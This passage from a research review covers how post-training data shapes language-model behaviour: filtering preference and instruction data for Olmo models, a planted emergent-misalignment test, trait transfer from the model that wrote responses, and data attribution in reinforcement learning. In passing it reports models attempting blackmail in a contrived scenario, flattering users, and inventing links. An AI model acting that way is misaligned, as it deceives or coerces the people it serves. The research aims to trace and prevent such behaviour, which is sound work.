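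The evidence that activations are the best way to rank the pairs is weaker. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Results for random removal varied by 1.5 percentage points, twice the difference between activations and toxicity scores at 30,000 pairs. The advantage over random removal is much larger, so the high-scoring pairs very probably caused much of the behaviour. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, compared with $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity scores.

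Removing all the pairs linked to four of the 20 models reduced compliance the most. These four models had written a disproportionate share of the chosen responses in the highest-scoring pairs. With the best of several ranking methods, the removal lowered compliance to 1.17%, an 85% reduction.

### Instruction data where removal rarely helped

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, Rosser and Lee report much less success with instruction data. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after mid-training and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the instruction data for the Think version. They then tried to remove seven behaviours that had become more common:

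- using bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning liberal on political questions;
- favouring the Chinese government's positions;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

The researchers scored the examples using four methods: EK-FAC, a version of Goodfire's activation method, a classifier trained on activations (a probe), and a language model that read each example (a judge). With any method, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% rarely reduced a behaviour more than random removal did. For instance, after the researchers removed the top 10%, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though only about 0.2% of examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern".

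Deleting the bold markers from every training example didn't reduce the share of the model's responses that contained bold text either. One apparent success, the probe's effect on ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest made the model refuse less often. A model trained only on coding problems refused no more than the mid-trained model, but it began to refuse when the researchers added the examples most associated with refusal. The other behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, all appeared after training on coding problems alone, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent.

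The behaviour Goodfire traced in OLMo 2 was also a change in refusal, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. They suggest that refusal depends on a limited set of examples that researchers can recognise. Neither shows this for an assistant's general style or opinions.

### A planted behaviour

The failures could also mean that the scoring methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee planted a behaviour with a known source by training a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice about one subject can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

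| Examples chosen by | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Removing the examples the judge chose eliminated the behaviour, so a general inability to recognise relevant examples is unlikely to explain its failures on the other behaviours. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random choice, although it found more of the financial examples than the activation method did. But this was an easy test, because the bad examples shared a subject and made up half the data, and because each method could remove half of all the examples, compared with at most a quarter in the main experiments.

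The main experiments also had limits that could hide a real effect. They used LoRA and only 1% of the data, and measured each behaviour with 100 questions. If a behaviour appears in half of the answers, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A judge rated only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for AI2's published version. Filtering might work differently on a complete training run.

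### Why removal can fail

Removing high-scoring examples does little to reduce a trait if every example contributes a little. Suppose each of 25,000 examples raises the log-odds of a trait by 0.0002. Together they raise it by 5, say from −3 to 2, which takes the trait's probability from 5% to 88%. Removing any 2,500 examples lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, which leaves the probability at 82%. If instead 1,000 examples contributed 0.005 each and the rest nothing, removing those 1,000 would bring the probability back to 5%.

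Rosser and Lee's results for two-sided framing seem to fit the case where every example contributes. When they removed more and more data in order of the judge's scores, the behaviour declined no faster than with random removal. But it is unclear how solutions to coding problems would each teach a little about politics. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired an assistant persona, a set of traits that tend to appear together, and that training on almost any assistant data brings it out. Olmo 3 could have learned such a persona from the instruction data in its mid-training.

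Several tests support this. The mid-trained model behaved more like the fine-tuned one when its responses began with "Okay," or when the researchers counted only usable answers. For some behaviours, this removed the difference entirely. The researchers also cut off the published model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It showed most of the same behaviours, except refusal and validating feelings. This test has the same weakness as the token comparisons in *The Unlocking Spell*, since the published model had already written the start of each response.

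They then fine-tuned a copy of Olmo 3 from before mid-training. Removing examples worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, and coding data alone reproduced less of the full dataset's effect. Mid-training seems to explain part of the failure, but not why removing examples didn't stop the mid-trained model from learning to validate feelings, which it apparently learned during fine-tuning.

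A third possibility is that traits come from the model that wrote the training responses. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this in an informal report on why filtering instruction data often fails. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data and varied which model wrote the responses. They looked for three traits of the ordinary Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, attempting blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it is wrong.

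Blackmail and doubts about the year persisted when the model was trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. When two other models wrote the responses, the trained model also tended to behave like the model that wrote them. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the responses. Like cross-tuning, this design replaces data instead of removing it, so the amount of training stays the same.

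The team then tested whether dropping responses had the same effect as replacing them. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest was enough to make the model doubt the year, while the opposite mixture prevented this doubt. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and trained on Gemini's other responses, the model still doubted the year. They found similar results for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role play.

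These results show why removing examples can be a poor test of whether a behaviour depends on them. If the remaining responses come from the same writer, they may still show enough of the trait to teach it, though more mildly. Similarly, if some of the many pages that name the capital of France are removed, the others can still teach the fact. Replacing responses, rather than only removing them, also gives the model examples of different behaviour.

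The researchers don't know which features of the responses carry the traits. They think subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated text, is an unlikely cause. It requires both models to have started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The three traits also responded differently to the changes, so the model wasn't simply adopting a complete Gemini persona.

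The writer's influence could also explain Rosser and Lee's results with coding data. If the same models wrote the coding solutions and the other responses, the solutions could carry some of the same traits. Having a different model rewrite the solutions would help separate the writer's influence from that of a persona learned in mid-training.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Scores for individual examples don't show what a model learns from the whole dataset. In OLMo 2's preference data, Goodfire also found pairs in which the chosen response refused a harmful request and the rejected one complied. Ranking the pairs doesn't explain why the model learned more from those that favoured compliance.

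In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels therefore tried to predict the overall effect of Olmo 3's preference data without training on it. According to a fuller account, *Where do LLM values come from*, they used nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them. Safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during instruction tuning and fell during DPO.

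To predict the changes during DPO, the researchers used example responses to find a direction $w$ in activation space for each value. They then measured how far the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones in that direction, on average over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{predicted change}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w\cdot\big[a(x_i,y_{c,i})-a(x_i,y_{r,i})\big].$$

The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, which affects many values at once, and the method may have detected little else. The fuller account calls its prediction results "somewhat inconclusive". It also reports that 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that the signal is spread widely through the data.

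Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predicted changes in more specific concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They grouped features that tend to appear together, then compared how often each group appeared in the chosen and rejected responses of Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its responses changed.

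The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, and 58% when the researchers predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt. The prompts came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the predictions hold for prompts from other sources.

The method correctly predicted that DPO would make the model comply with more harmful requests. It also found effects that an ordinary evaluation could miss. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that general tests of sycophancy showed little change, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The model also gave more links in answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented.

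Finding the relevant examples didn't always let the researchers prevent the behaviour. They removed preference pairs that taught the model to write a crude kind of fan fiction, but DPO still made it somewhat more willing to do so. The instruction data contained many more similar examples, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned. Of four such narrow behaviours, only inventing links fell significantly, and it remained more common than before DPO.

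Bhalla and colleagues had more success with formatting. Leaving out the tokens associated with bold text, tables or emoji brought formatting close to its level before DPO. This is compatible with Rosser and Lee's failure to remove bold text from instruction tuning, because Bhalla and colleagues only had to undo the increase from DPO. Their model could still use the formatting it had learned earlier.

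They also tried changing the reward. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept, training can use

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Unlike filtering, this can push the model further away from the concept than the original data would. Of the methods they tested, it was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

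### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of responses to filter. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm often used for RLHF, the model generates a batch of responses, learns from them, and then generates the next batch. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring the data within one such round by comparing gradients.

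Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied this idea to reasoning problems. In each round, they calculated a gradient for every response and for a separate set of worked solutions that show how people would want the model to reason. Each response $z$ received the score

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{solutions}}.$$

If the score is positive, training on the response should also make the worked solutions more likely. The researchers discarded responses with negative scores and gave more weight to those with higher scores.

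Llama-3-8B answered 68.3% of GSM8K problems correctly when trained with this method and 55.7% when trained with ordinary PPO. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method was significantly better in 36 of 45 settings. Discarding half the responses at random worked less well in a test on the smallest model. But some of the improvement may come from the worked solutions, which the method uses during reinforcement learning and ordinary PPO doesn't.

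The scores may also help identify faulty reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward misses. Among responses with correct answers, those with negative scores more often skipped essential steps or reached the answer through flawed logic, according to GPT-4o.

A response can also affect later rounds, because it changes the model that writes the next responses. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found that data which looked harmful within one round of a lunar-landing simulation could be helpful in the long run. They define a response's influence as the effect of removing it and continuing the training, including any changes in what the model generates afterwards. If $\Delta_t$ is the resulting change in the weights at the start of round $t$, then for small changes

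$$\Delta_{t+1}=(A_t+S_t)\,\Delta_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ describes how the change carries through the training updates if the later responses stay the same. $S_t$ adds the effect of the different responses that the changed model would generate.

The researchers tested this on two simulated robots by removing data, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the actual effects, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient method. Leaving out $S_t$ made almost no difference and would reduce the computation needed. However, this comparison covered only two rounds of training, and the effect of changed responses could build up over a longer run, such as those in *Echo Chamber*, where one style of solution displaced the others.
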